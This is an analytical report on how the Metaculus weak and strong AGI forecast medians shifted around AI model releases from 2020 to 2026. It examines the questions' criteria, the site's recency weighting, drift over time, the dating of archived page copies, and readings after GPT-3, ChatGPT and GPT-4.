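# How Metaculus AGI forecasts moved with AI model releases, 2020 to 2026

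## What do the two Metaculus AGI questions ask, and how is their median produced?

Metaculus is a public website that combines people's forecasts of future events into one. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin and the data scientist Max Wainwright founded it in 2015. Forecasters state probabilities, which Metaculus scores against the outcome, but they don't stake anything as they would in a betting market. Since 2020 the site has run two questions about the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means a machine that can handle the wide range of mental tasks that people handle. One, called the "weak question" here, sets a fairly low bar for AGI, and the other, the "strong question", sets a higher one.

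Metaculus (2025) counted the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, the Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin and the journalist Matthew Yglesias among those who had cited its forecasts. To judge whether a shift in the AGI dates shortly after a company releases a new model reflects forecasters' opinion of that model, readers need to know exactly how the questions are worded and how the site combines nearly two thousand opinions into a single date.

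### The tests

The weak question is number 3479 on the site and opened on 18 January 2020. Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, signs with a first name only, and is probably Aguirre. The question can stay open until the year 2200. To settle it, a single system has to do four things, all of them easy for a typical college-educated person:

- Reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, a contest in which judges exchange typed messages and try to tell the program from a person.
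- Score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd sentences, where only common sense shows which noun a pronoun refers to.
- Reach the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data.
- Learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen image and explore all 24 rooms, on the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

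The strong question, number 5121, followed on 23 August 2020. Its author is Matthew Barnett. The play-money prediction market Manifold runs a copy of it, and Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* gives the conditions in full. Here it is enough that "at least some humans" could meet them:

- Reliably pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges have instructions to ask hard questions and unmask the machine.
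- Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent, given a suitable robot body and ordinary written instructions.
- Average at least 90% on a broad knowledge test by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues (now usually called MMLU), with no subject below 75%.
- Solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a collection of programming exercises, with its first answer to each.

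Both questions require a "unified" system, which should be able, for instance, to explain its reasoning on an exam problem or report on its progress while it builds the model car. A chatbot combined with a separate game-playing program, such as a chess engine, would not qualify. The system must also meet all four conditions, so the date depends on whichever one is met last. A new model that is much better at mathematics gives little reason to change the date to a forecaster who thinks the obstacle is the model car or Montezuma's Revenge, which was the subject of demonstrations in 2026.

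Either question can be settled without a formal test if developers state confidently and credibly that their system could meet the conditions. If people dispute a claim under the weak question, the question's author and two AI experts vote on it. Under the strong question, such a committee vote is one of three ways to reach an answer, and the earliest counts. Both questions use the date when someone first publicly described the system and its capabilities, even if the ruling comes later. Forecasters therefore have to predict what developers will choose to demonstrate or claim as well as what machines will be able to do, since companies have no obvious commercial reason to take steps such as keeping SAT papers out of their training data.

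### Changes of wording

The text of both questions has changed since 2020. The weak question was first titled Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, and its text called any system that met the conditions "an artificial general intelligence". By March 2023 the label had become "weakly general". A copy of that month's text, headed Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020), has the same four tests as the early version, including the same limit on SAT exams. The new label therefore changed nothing for anyone who forecast from the tests. It is unclear how many did so, and a forecaster who went by the title could reasonably have given an earlier date for "weakly general" AI than for AGI without qualification.

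The strong question's wording changed more. Hendrycks and colleagues released APPS in May 2021, nine months after the question opened, and the assembly test involves a "circa-2021" model car, so at least these parts must come from a later edit. If the programming test was an addition, it can't have made the question easier, so any effect on the forecasts would have been towards later dates. According to the Metaculus FAQ, administrators may clarify an open question when its criteria conflict or lack detail, preferably soon after it opens, because forecasters who answered the old text can otherwise lose points through no fault of their own.

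### What a forecaster submits

Metaculus forecasters answer these questions by spreading 100% probability across possible dates. They draw up to five bell-shaped curves on a timeline and choose how much weight each one gets. For example, a forecaster might put a tall, narrow curve around 2029 and a low, broad one around 2050 to cover the possibility that current methods stall. The timeline is open-ended, so forecasters can also assign some probability to dates after the last year shown.

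The site then merges these curves. In its FAQ Metaculus describes the result, which it calls the community prediction, as a median of users' forecasts with more weight on recent ones. For questions with a range of answers the procedure is a little different from taking the middle one of many dates. As *Assessing Human Judgment Forecasts in the Rapid Spread of the Mpox Outbreak* (2024) sets out for a group of Metaculus questions on that epidemic, the combined curve is a weighted sum of the individual curves. For any date t, the community's probability that the event will have happened by then is

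F(t) = w₁F₁(t) + w₂F₂(t) + … + wₙFₙ(t),

where Fᵢ(t) is the probability that forecaster i gives for the same date and the weights w add up to one. The median is the date at which F(t) reaches 50%. The quartiles are the dates at which it reaches 25% and 75%. One consequence is that the distance between the quartiles mixes two things, the doubt in each forecaster's mind and the disagreement between forecasters. A crowd of people who were each quite sure of a different decade would produce a very wide curve.

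A "reading" is the value that the page showed on a given day. In the reading of 20 June 2026, for example, the strong question had a median of February 2033 and quartiles of 20 March 2029 and June 2041, from about 1,900 forecasters. These dates correspond to a one in four chance that the announcement comes before 20 March 2029, an even chance that it comes by February 2033, and a one in four chance that it comes after June 2041 or never. The weak question had a median of 23 June 2028 and quartiles of 11 November 2026 and March 2032.

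These ranges are skewed towards later dates. The strong question's lower quartile is just under four years before the median, and its upper quartile is more than eight years after it. Some skew is almost unavoidable, because forecasters can't put probability on dates that have passed but can put it on any later date, even in the next century. The formal conditions probably add to the skew, because a capable system might exist for years before anyone tests it on the required tasks, such as building a model Ferrari.

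For this reason the median is a better summary than an average date. In July 2025, the community's median on the weak question, Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), was 2 May 2027, with 1.5% of the probability beyond 2200. Even if all of that 1.5% were exactly at 2200, the average would be about two and a half years later than if it were at the median. In the online discussion *Metaculus and medians*, one commenter complained that medians hide the upper tail, and another gave the weak question as a case where an expected value would be silly. I think both are right, but about different uses of the forecast.

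 The price of the median is that it does not respond at all when doubters move their dates from 2060 to 2100.

### How the site weights recent forecasts

Metaculus computes the median from each forecaster's latest forecast, giving newer forecasts more weight. It ranks the n forecasts from oldest (1) to newest (n) and weights the forecast with rank r in proportion to e^√r. Near the top of the ranking, a forecast k places behind the newest has about e^(−k/(2√n)) times the newest one's weight, so it takes roughly √n new forecasts before the median can shift substantially. The strong question has 1,900 forecasters, so √n is about 44. The newest 44 forecasts have about 40% of the total weight, compared with just over 2% under equal weighting. The newest 60 or so have half, and the newest 190 have about nine-tenths.

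The total number of forecasters is therefore a poor guide to how many opinions the median reflects at a given time. A few dozen people who forecast in the week after a model release can move the date by themselves, and they may not be representative of the other 1,800.

Old forecasts do not seem to expire, since the FAQ mentions only a button for withdrawing them. Metaculus introduced the button between mid-2024 and early 2025 for people who did not want to keep their forecasts up to date. A forecast from 2020 whose author never came back therefore probably still stands. Such forecasts hardly affect the median, because on a question with 1,900 forecasts the older half together holds about two millionths of the weight. An expiry rule would mainly reduce n, and therefore the number of new forecasts needed to shift the median.

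Recent forecasts can also be stale because they copy older ones. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) argues that the scoring rules of the time rewarded people for copying the community's forecast, and that these people seldom returned to update. This made the combined forecast "sticky", or slow to reflect news. Recency weighting only partly fixes this, because a newcomer who copies the existing median gets full weight and helps keep the date where it is. Metaculus has since dropped the points system that the paper criticized, so the problem may be smaller today.

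### Four ways a median can move

The median can move because forecasters revise their forecasts. People usually have this in mind when they connect a new date with a new model, but some of these movements involve no change of opinion. Metaculus' *Now You Can Reaffirm Your Predictions* introduced a button that re-enters an old forecast at its old value. The forecast then counts as recent and regains its weight, which moves the median towards it. Withdrawals can also move the median. In the FAQ's example, three forecasters are at 80%, 60% and 20% on a yes-or-no question. When the one at 60% withdraws, the community prediction drops from 60% to 50%, although the other two have not changed their forecasts.

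New forecasters may join with different views from existing ones. Metaculus reported record sign-ups in early 2025, when a contest with the investment firm Bridgewater Associates drew more than 17,000 registrations. Few of them can have forecast on the weak question, which had 1,663 forecasters in total that July. But at that size, about 41 newcomers would have been enough to move the median noticeably. If a burst of publicity about AI brings in people who are more excited about it than existing forecasters, the median moves earlier even if the existing forecasters have learned nothing new.

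Each month that passes without the event rules out the dates in that month, leaving the remaining probability on later dates. Forecasters who keep their curves up to date will therefore shift them later, even without discouraging news.

Finally, the question or the weighting may change. The strong question's tests, for example, were edited. The formula for the weights could also change, though Metaculus still labels the community prediction "recency_weighted" in its revised data interface, which suggests that recent forecasts still get more weight. Older accounts can also confuse the community prediction with the "Metaculus Prediction", a separate aggregate that gave more weight to forecasters with good records and that the site deprecated in November 2024, so two published dates may differ because they were calculated differently.

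## How can one tell whether a model release moved the median?

A few dozen new forecasters, or a few dozen existing ones who reaffirm their predictions, can shift the median on either question. A move to an earlier date in the weeks after a release therefore doesn't prove that the new model impressed anyone. Showing that requires a comparison with some safeguards and accurate dates for the medians being compared.

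### The before-and-after test

The simplest test compares the median shortly before a release with the median shortly after. The difference is evidence of an effect only if it is larger than the median's ordinary fluctuations and no other news from the same weeks explains it equally well.

For example, OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. In a copy of Anthony's weak question from 18 July, the median was 2 May 2027. In a copy from 31 August, it was 19 April 2027, 13 days earlier. Over the same 44 days, both quartiles moved later, the lower one by 12 days and the upper one by 27.

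A thirteen-day shift in the median is too small to mean anything. According to Metaculus' guide to its API, which programs use to fetch the site's data, a forecast on this type of question normally consists of 201 points along the timeline. On a timeline from 2020 to 2200, those points are eleven months apart on average. The weak question's axis puts more of them in the near years, but a median given to the exact day must still be interpolated. Who happens to join also adds noise. Between two older copies of the weak question, the median moved 22 days earlier while the number of forecasters rose only from 1,516 to 1,523.

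The quartiles show roughly how far a change of opinion moves each median. In the 20 June 2026 copy of the Metaculus data, the crowd put 25% of its probability on the 590 days before the weak question's median and another 25% on the roughly 1,360 days after it. One percentage point therefore corresponded to about 24 days on the early side and 54 on the late side. On the strong question, it corresponded to about 57 and 122 days. If the crowd became one point less confident of arrival by the current median date, the weak median would move almost two months later and the strong median four months. A shift of a few weeks on the weak question, or a few months on the strong one, is therefore weak evidence that a release had an effect.

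Other news is harder to account for because there is nearly always some. On 30 October 2025, the page for Anthony's question showed three headlines from the previous week. In one, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised a "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028. In another, the head of the software company Replit said the economy didn't need true AGI. If a model had come out that week, no one could have separated its effect on the median from the effect of this news using only two readings.

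### Expected releases and slow revisions

Forecasters don't wait for release day. If they already expect a strong model in August, their June forecasts allow for it, and the release should move the median only to the extent that it surprises them. Suppose they think a strong release 90% likely and a disappointing one 10% likely. Suppose also that they would give AGI a 52% chance of arriving by the current median date after a strong release, and a 32% chance after a disappointing one. Their forecast before the release is the weighted average:

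0.9 × 52% + 0.1 × 32% = 50%.

The strong release then adds only two points. On the weak question as it stood in June 2026, this would bring the median forward by about seven weeks, not far above the noise. A disappointing release would take away 18 points, so most of the 20-point difference that model quality makes to these forecasters shows up only if the model disappoints.

A flat median after a release is poor evidence that forecasters thought the model unimportant. They may have raised their expectations over months of previews, leaks and test results, so comparing the median before and after any single date would miss the change. The choice of release date also matters, because companies often announce a model and its scores before the public can use it, and most of the surprise then comes with the announcement.

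Slow updating can also hide a release's effect. With recency weighting, about 41 new forecasts had to come in before the weak median could shift substantially in the summer of 2025. Between 18 July and 31 August, the number of forecasters rose from 1,663 to 1,674. At that pace, newcomers alone would have taken more than five months to supply 41 forecasts. Any quick reaction to GPT-5 therefore had to come mostly from existing forecasters updating their forecasts, and the page doesn't show how many did. The 13-day shift could mean that forecasters found GPT-5 about as good as expected, or that most had not yet returned to update.

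According to its current FAQ, Metaculus automatically withdraws forecasts that forecasters don't renew, by default after 10% of a question's lifetime. The weak question is due to run for 180 years, so unless forecasters choose a shorter period in their settings, their old forecasts stay in place for 18 years, which is longer than the period this report covers.

A longer gap between the two readings gives forecasters more time to revise, but it also gives unrelated news more time to affect the median. Taking readings a few weeks before and after the release is a reasonable compromise, though the record often lacks data for those dates.

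### Passage-of-time drift

Even if no one learns anything about AI, the median ought to move later as time passes without AGI. Let F(x) be the probability that forecasters originally gave for the event by date x. Once day t has passed without the event, they have to drop the probability F(t) that they had put on dates up to t, and scale up the rest so that it again adds to 100%. The chance that the event happens by some later date x becomes

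(F(x) − F(t)) / (1 − F(t)).

The new median m is the date at which this equals one half, which gives

F(m) = (1 + F(t)) / 2.

If AGI has the same chance of arriving each year, the median date moves one day later for each day that AGI doesn't arrive. With a 10% yearly chance, for example, the median is about 6.6 years away, and if AGI hasn't arrived a year later, it is still about 6.6 years away. In this case F(x) = 1 − e^(−λx), where λ is the constant rate, and the median date at time t is m = t + (ln 2)/λ.

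Actual forecasts are less regular. In general, the median moves f(t)/(2f(m)) days per day, where f(t) and f(m) are the probabilities that the original curve puts on today and on the current median date. The median can move several days per day if forecasters think AGI is much more likely next month than in a month around the median, and it will barely move if they give AGI almost no chance of arriving in the coming year.

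The drift could be fast for the weak question. On 20 June 2026, its median was 23 June 2028 and its quartiles were 11 November 2026 and March 2032. Suppose that 11 November passed without the event and no one changed their view. F(t) would then be 25%, so the new median would be the date when the old curve reached 62.5%. The page doesn't show that date, but it must lie between the old median (50%) and the old upper quartile (75%). If forecasters thought AGI was no more likely in a later month than in an earlier one over that stretch, the new median would be no later than the midpoint, early May 2030. The median would therefore move later by up to 22 months in less than five months.

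Now suppose instead that the median was still 23 June 2028 on 11 November. Under the old curve, the chance of AGI by that date would have fallen from 50% to (50 − 25)/(100 − 25), or one third, because the period holding the first 25% of the probability had passed without AGI. To bring it back to 50%, forecasters must have come to expect AGI sooner than before, even though a chart of the median would show no change.

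Tracking the time remaining until the median date helps somewhat, because without news it stays the same if the forecast assumes a constant yearly chance of AGI. With other probability curves, it changes even when nobody's views do. In the example, it would go from 734 days to anywhere between 590 and about 1,270.

As far as its documentation shows, Metaculus doesn't do this arithmetic for its users. It leaves each forecaster's curve as entered, including any probability on dates that have since passed. The drift reaches the published median only when forecasters return to the question or new ones join, and a big release can bring them back. Someone who returns after eight months to react to a new model also has eight months of drift to enter. The median could therefore move to a later date even after a release that impressed everyone, and comparing the medians before and after would wrongly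 suggest that the model had disappointed forecasters.

### Dating the copies

Much of the evidence on past medians consists of copies of the question pages in web archives, search indexes and other sites' caches. A copy's content can be considerably older than its storage date. The table orders some copies by the number of forecasters they show.

| Question | Forecasters | Median shown | Stored |
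|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 1,516 | 12 November 2027 | Autumn 2025 |
| Weak | 1,523 | 21 October 2027 | February and November 2025 |
| Weak | 1,554 | 11 December 2026 | 21 December 2024 |
| Weak | 1,663 | 2 May 2027 | 18 July 2025 |
| Weak | 1,674 | 19 April 2027 | 31 August 2025 |
| Strong | 1,421 | 29 November 2031 | Autumn 2025 |
| Strong | 1,499 | 4 April 2030 | 22 February 2025 |
| Strong | 1,741 | July 2032 | 9 August 2025 |

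The number of people who have ever forecast on a question should seldom fall. Metaculus' weak question had 1,554 forecasters in the copy of 21 December 2024, so the copies with 1,516 and 1,523 must be older, whatever their storage dates. The copy with 1,523 has two storage dates nine months apart, and at most one can be right. Similarly, the strong question's copy with 1,421 forecasters must be older than the copies from February 2025, with 1,499, and August 2025, with 1,741.

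Anyone who accepted the February date on the copy with 1,523 forecasters would wrongly conclude that the weak median had moved ten months later since December, just after OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3. The error in the copy with 1,516 forecasters is harder to catch. Its median of 12 November 2027 is within four weeks of the genuine reading for 30 October 2025, which was 17 October 2027, so the copy's date looks plausible. Only the forecaster count shows that it is wrong.

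The date a copy of a page was stored is normally the latest date its content can have, and news on the page can show the earliest. The copy stored on 30 October 2025 has two headlines from 29 October, which dates its content to within about a day.

Forecaster counts became less useful for dating copies of a question's page when the site began to round them. The weak question had "1.7k" forecasters in both October 2025 and June 2026. Comment counts can be used instead, since they rose from 565 to 617 over the same period. Longterm Wiki, a reference site that keeps copies of pages it cites, has an undated copy with 592 comments and a median of 11 April 2028. A steady rate of comments would date that copy to about the end of February 2026, but the rate varies, so the estimate could easily be several weeks off. This method fails on the strong question because too few comments were added. Longterm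 Wiki's copy of 15 March 2026 has 650, and there were only four more by 20 June.

A storage label may also be too early. A search index dates one Metaculus page 26 July 2026. On that page, the weak median is 3 September 2027 and the strong median is 8 November 2030, both much earlier than in June. The weak question has 682 comments, 65 more than on 20 June, whereas the previous 52 took almost eight months to accumulate. Discussion may have surged that summer, or the index may have refreshed the text and kept an old date. The reading certainly dates from after 20 June, but the label alone doesn't establish that it is from July.

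### The full forecast history

Metaculus has the complete record, which would make most of this inference unnecessary. According to the Metaculus API reference, the API provides the full history of the community prediction for any question. Each entry in the history has a start time, a median, an interval around it and the number of forecasters. The API guide also describes a download of individual and combined forecasts, with the option to include comments. The download leaves out some data points by default, but users can change a setting to include them.

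With these files one could measure ordinary fluctuations, for instance by comparing the month after each release with the months without one. One could also request a version of the median that gives every forecast equal weight. If the usual median jumped after a release and the equal-weight one hardly moved, a small group of recent forecasters caused the jump. And if the individual forecasts show which user made them, one could separate people who changed their minds from people who had just joined.

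Access is difficult because every request needs a token from a registered account, and some accounts may not be enough. In March 2026, lsabor proposed tests for the site's code that distinguish between several levels of access (*Issue/4466/api access/manual testing*, 2026). One test checks that "restricted" accounts can't see the community prediction, except for certain projects. The tests are only a draft and don't prove how the live site treats an ordinary user, but they suggest that a free token might return the questions without the community prediction.

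### Evidence on causes

Even a perfect daily history would show only when the median moved. To find out why, one has to read what forecasters wrote. According to Longterm Wiki's summary of the strong question, predictions "have historically shifted earlier" as AI capabilities advanced. That may well be true over several years even if no single release had a measurable effect.

Comments are the best evidence of whether a release moved the median. The API gives the time of each comment and records whether its author attached a forecast. A comment that was posted the week of a release, names the model and includes a new forecast is about the most direct evidence available. The weak question had only 617 comments in its first six years, and some Metaculus users comment often, so most of its 1,700 forecasters have probably never explained their forecasts. Those who have are likely the ones with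 strong opinions.

Readers can also vote that a comment changed their mind. These votes are more relevant here than ordinary upvotes, though they don't show which way readers' views changed or by how much. They count for 40% of Metaculus's weekly ranking of comments, the same as upvotes.

The other 20% comes from "key factors", short statements that users add about what might influence a forecast, each labelled with a direction. On a question about when AI will settle the site's own questions, Metaculus (2023) shows visitors an empty panel and invites them to fill it. The labels on the AGI questions look inconsistent. In October 2025, the top factor on the weak AGI question was a Chinese war over Taiwan, where most of the world's advanced chips are made, and it was labelled "Earlier". The user who added it may have meant that the war would come earlier than the AI. Reliable AI agents and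 long-term contracts for computing power were both labelled "later", though they ought to speed up AGI's arrival.

The votes are no better as evidence. The five factors on that page had 50 votes in total, 22 of them on the idea that AGI would come later if an AI enrolled at an art school in Vienna, evidently a joke about Hitler's rejection by the academy there. Voters rate a factor's impact as low, moderate or high, and the score Metaculus computes from their votes ignores the direction of that impact. A high score can't show that anyone changed a forecast, let alone that a particular model was the reason.

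## Did GPT-3 move the forecasts, and why did they drift later in 2021?

In May 2020, OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3, a language model more than a hundred times the size of its predecessor, GPT-2. By mid-July, people with early access were posting demonstrations online. Metaculus opened the strong question on 23 August, when forecasters could already know about GPT-3, so only the weak question has forecasts from both before and after GPT-3 was announced.

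The weak median fell during 2020, probably by more than a decade, and by October 2021 it had risen most of the way back. The fall could well be a response to GPT-3, but there are no known readings between early 2020 and August, so it could also have come before the GPT-3 paper.

### The readings

The median before GPT-3 is known only indirectly. In spring 2023, the technology news site The Decoder reported that the median for the weak question was January 2026, about 25 years earlier than in early 2020 (*Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human like AI by 2026*). That implies an early-2020 median of about 2051. The article's summary box instead compares the date with "a year ago", but this can't be right for the weak question, because Leong (2022), in *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction*, put that median at 2036 on 12 April 2022, after a fall of six years.

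A date around 2051 is also plausible for a new question. Forecasters could read about two expert surveys in the question's original text on Metaculus. In one, half of the researchers expected even odds of "high level machine intelligence" by 2040. In the other, the quartiles ran from 2040 to well past 2100.

Most of the later readings come from people who commented on Leong's post and took the dates from the site's graph. Greg Colbourn noted a low of 2032 in August 2020 and a high of 2047 by October 2021. The commenter AllAmericanBreakfast found the median still at 2032 in November 2020. The only reading published at the time, in the Astral Codex Ten post *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021), was a median of 2036 with quartiles of 2029 and 2059.

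| Date of reading | Weak median | Time remaining | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | about 2051 | about 31 years | The Decoder, by subtraction |
| August 2020 | 2032 | about 12 years | Comment on Leong |
| November 2020 | 2032 | about 12 years | Comment on Leong |
| 8 February 2021 | 2036 | about 15 years | Astral Codex Ten |
| October 2021 | 2047 | about 26 years | Comment on Leong |

For the strong question, the closest available forecast in time is mid-2057, which The Decoder gives for spring 2022. The forecast may have drifted to that date, but there is no earlier reading to compare it with.

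Few people were forecasting on the weak question in 2020. Another commenter on Leong's post, basil.halperin, counted 284 forecasters about a month before 12 April 2022, so there were almost certainly fewer in 2020. A related question, Metaculus' *As of July 1, 2022, when will top forecasters expect the first* (2020), opened on 15 July 2020, in the middle of the GPT-3 demonstrations, and attracted 81 forecasters in the 21 months before it closed. If the weak question had 100 forecasters that summer and the site used its present formula, the newest ten forecasts carried more than 40% of the weight, so a handful of enthusiasts could have moved the median by years.

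### Opinion in the summer of 2020

Some AI results clearly move a Metaculus forecast. According to Astral Codex Ten, forecasters in 2016 gave a Go program a 30% chance of beating a professional player, then raised it to about 90% on the news that DeepMind's AlphaGo had beaten Fan Hui. That match nearly settled the question. GPT-3 did not come close to settling the weak AGI question, because it worked only with text and could neither take the SAT from images of the pages nor learn Montezuma's Revenge from the screen. It could bring the forecast date forward only by changing forecasters' minds about how soon AI would pass the remaining tests.

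There is good evidence that GPT-3 changed some minds. In one online discussion of the demonstrations, a commenter moved from a 50% chance of human-level AGI within 40 years to a 50% chance within 10. Another said GPT-3 was roughly what they had expected, and that any change in their forecast would only correct a misjudgement of GPT-2 the year before.

Irpan (2020) explains a smaller revision in *My AI Timelines Have Sped Up*. In 2015 he had put even odds on AGI by 2050, and on 18 August 2020 he changed this to 2045. He moved his 10% date from 2045 to 2035 and left his 90% date at 2070. He made the revision partly because he had expected progress to slow as people had to label ever larger training sets by hand, but GPT-3 had learned from web text that nobody needed to check sentence by sentence. He also raised the share of progress he credited to computing power from 50% to 65%. Models had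 kept improving across the hundredfold increase from GPT-2 to GPT-3, and he saw no good reason to be confident that another hundredfold increase would bring nothing qualitatively new.

Even so, GPT-3 can't account for all of the five years. Irpan writes that he had updated his dates before people started trying the model, and that it prompted him to explain why. A forecaster like him would have moved the Metaculus median before the demonstrations, or even before the paper. He also defines AGI as a system that matches people at 95% or more of economically valuable work, which is much more demanding than the weak question's four tests.

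The same month, participants in *Forecasting Thread AI Timelines* (2020) posted their own probability curves for human-level AGI. One gave a 25% chance that existing methods would be enough, most likely around 2029. This participant multiplied the probabilities of three steps: building a language model with human-level ability (3/4), adding vision (2/3) and adding action in the world (1/2). The first estimate relied on GPT-3, since it assumed that developers could build models a thousand times larger. The participant spread the other 75% evenly over the next hundred years or so, in case AGI needed fundamental breakthroughs. Another participant thought that "lots of people have updated too much on GPT-3" and that current methods still lacked key insights. A third expected that even much larger versions would be unable to plan over the long term.

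*Reflections on AI Timelines Forecasting Thread* gives a combined median of June 2047 for the 14 forecasts, weighted by readers' votes. The weak question's median was 2032 at the time, 15 years earlier. Both groups had seen GPT-3, so most of that gap probably comes from the weak question's easier tests. Those tests could also explain the fall during 2020, because people who first answered the question in its original title would have moved to earlier dates once they read the conditions closely. In April 2022 Ryan Carey, commenting on Leong's post, described the four tasks as "already almost solved". Some forecasters may have reached that view in the spring of 2020 without GPT-3.

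### The size of the reversal

People who later plotted the AGI forecasts found that the predicted dates moved back through all of 2021, even though research on scaling up models was producing strong results. They disagreed about when the drift ended. The forecast moved four years later between November 2020 and February 2021, and another eleven by October, but years are a poor measure of how far opinion moved because the forecasts' probability curve was so lopsided.

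In the February forecast, 25% of the probability fell in the seven years before the median and another 25% in the 23 years after it. Each percentage point therefore covered about three and a half months before the median and eleven months after it. If the probability was spread evenly within each of those periods, the February forecast gave about a 36% chance of arrival by 2032 and a 62% chance by 2047. In November forecasters had given a 50% chance of arrival by 2032, so they had taken about 14 points off by February. Between February and October, they took about 12 points off the chance of arrival by 2047.

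On this measure, opinion moved at least as much in the three months before February 2021 as in the eight months after it. The readings are rounded to whole years and the even spread is a simplification, so the earlier move may have been the same size as the later one, or smaller. Still, a large part of the reversal had happened by early February, within nine months of the GPT-3 paper, and an explanation that applies only to 2021 doesn't account for that part.

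### Candidate explanations

The passage of time without AGI accounts for little of the eleven-year drift. The February curve had 25% of its probability before 2029. Spread evenly, that is about 2% in the eight months to October 2021. Removing 2% puts the new median where the old curve reached 51%, less than a year later. Astral Codex Ten read the curve as giving a 10% chance of arrival "within a few years". Even if all of that 10% had fallen in those eight months, the new median would have been at the old curve's 55% point, between four and five years later.

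Colbourn asked whether the median rose because OpenAI had not announced a GPT-4. The timing only partly fits. OpenAI released GPT-2 in February 2019 and GPT-3 fifteen months later, so at that pace a successor would have been due around August 2021. The median had already begun to move in the winter of 2020 to 2021, when nobody had reason to consider GPT-4 late. Disappointment could have added to the drift in the second half of 2021, but there is no reading between February and October to show whether the drift sped up. There were also plenty of large models from other developers. A participant in the *Forecasting Thread AI Timelines* estimated that the number publicly known rose from at most ten in 2020 to between ten and a hundred in 2021.

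Forecasters may also have learned that scaling up was harder than it had looked. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose dates were among the earliest in that thread, returned to it a year later and gave AGI a somewhat lower chance of arriving between 2020 and 2025. He wrote that much larger models would take a lot of software engineering as well as money, and that an increase of ten thousand times or more would require new chip factories. He added that 2020 had passed without AGI. These are good reasons to lower the odds of AGI in the near term, but his median still moved slightly earlier, to 2030.

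Two other participants reported earlier dates when they returned to the thread. One went from January 2079 to about 2060, partly because of the potential for massive investment, and the other moved to about 2045. Their updates are undated and may come from 2022 or later. People who return to an old thread are unlikely to be typical, and these participants were forecasting a harder event than the one in the weak question. But if the research news of 2021 had been plainly discouraging, at least some of the people who followed it most closely should have moved their dates later, as the Metaculus median did.

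Chance matters more than it would with today's larger crowd. Because of the weighting, the combined forecast is as noisy as an equal-weight average of far fewer people. The equivalent number is

(w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)² / (w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²),

which comes to about 34 for 100 forecasters and 62 for 284. Suppose that forecasters' probabilities of arrival by a given date typically differ from the average by 25 points. Two readings from separate random draws of forecasters would then typically differ by between four and a half and six points, with no change in opinion at all. On the late side of the February curve, that is four or five years. The whole movement from 2032 to 2047 is about 26 points, at least four times as much.

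Random noise could therefore explain why the peak was 2047 rather than, say, 2043, particularly since Colbourn picked the highest and lowest points on the graph. It does not explain the whole reversal well, unless forecasters arrived in groups that shared an opinion.

The most likely explanation for the later drift seems to be that GPT-3 drew a burst of excited forecasters to the question in the summer of 2020, who then stopped updating while other people kept forecasting. The evidence for this is indirect. Forecasts lose weight only when newer ones arrive, so if everyone had simply lost interest, the median would have stayed at 2032. But new forecasts quickly outweigh old ones. For example, if a question with 150 forecasts receives 50 more, and none of the original forecasters returns, the newest 50 hold about 87% of the weight. The median would then have moved back towards the date that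 less excited people had in mind all along. This closely fits the median's path from about 2051 to 2032 and back to 2047, and a reversal that was well under way by February 2021.

The new forecasts could have come from newcomers who predicted later dates or from existing forecasters who had become less impressed by GPT-3. The medians would look the same either way. Newcomers are plausible, since a post on a widely read blog such as Astral Codex Ten may have sent people to the question in February 2021.

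AllAmericanBreakfast suspected something similar, in the opposite direction, in April 2022. About 60 people, a fifth of the existing total, had joined the weak question within a few days, and the commenter could not tell whether the median had moved earlier because of "a thoughtful update" or because a crowd was following the excitement. Basil.halperin wanted to separate old forecasters who had changed their minds from new ones who gave earlier dates. At least two forecaster counts are available for 2022, but none are available for 2020 or 2021.

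## How much of the fall of 2022 and 2023 followed ChatGPT and GPT-4?

Measured in calendar years, most of the fall in both the weak and strong AGI medians came before OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. OpenAI released the language model GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Soon afterward, The Decoder reported a weak median of January 2026, down from October 2042 about a year earlier, and a strong median of October 2031, down from mid-2057. The article credited recent advances, "especially in language models".

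### The readings

The best record of the weak median in 2022 is a personal blog post, *Is the world coming to an end in 2033?* (2022), which gives eight dated readings of the Metaculus page between April and December. The strong question has fewer readings. Two are in a comment by artifex on *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (Jotto999, 2022). artifex refers only to "the general AI question", but the weak median was already 2029 by then, so this must be the strong one. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) gives both medians as they stood a month before ChatGPT's release. *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* (2022), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, is another source for mid-April.

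| Date of reading | Weak median | Strong median | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2022, before the fall | October 2042 | mid-2057 | The Decoder |
| 12 April 2022 | 2036 | | Leong |
| 18 April 2022 | 2033 | | *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* |
| 21 April 2022 | 30 January 2032 | | *Is the world coming to an end in 2033?* |
| 19 June 2022 | 9 January 2029 | | *Is the world coming to an end in 2033?* |
| July 2022 | | 28 June 2036 | Comment on Jotto999 |
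| September 2022 | | 30 July 2043 | Comment on Jotto999 |
| 31 October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 | Hadshar |
| 9 December 2022 | 30 October 2027 | | *Is the world coming to an end in 2033?* |
| Spring 2023, after GPT-4 | January 2026 | October 2031 | The Decoder |

The strong median fell by just under 26 years, and about 17 years of that fall, or two thirds, had happened by 31 October 2022. That share would be more than 80% using the July reading instead, and only a little over half using the September one. The weak median fell by almost 17 years, around 14 of them by the end of October.

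Accounts differ on how much of the strong median's fall came in the spring. The World Economic Forum's *Here's how experts see AI developing over the coming years* (2023), whose text dates from November 2022, put the spring fall at about a decade. Rob Bensinger, another commenter on Jotto999's essay, mentioned a move from 2052 to 2035. He didn't name the question, but he probably meant the strong one, because the weak median was already earlier than 2035 when the essay appeared in May.

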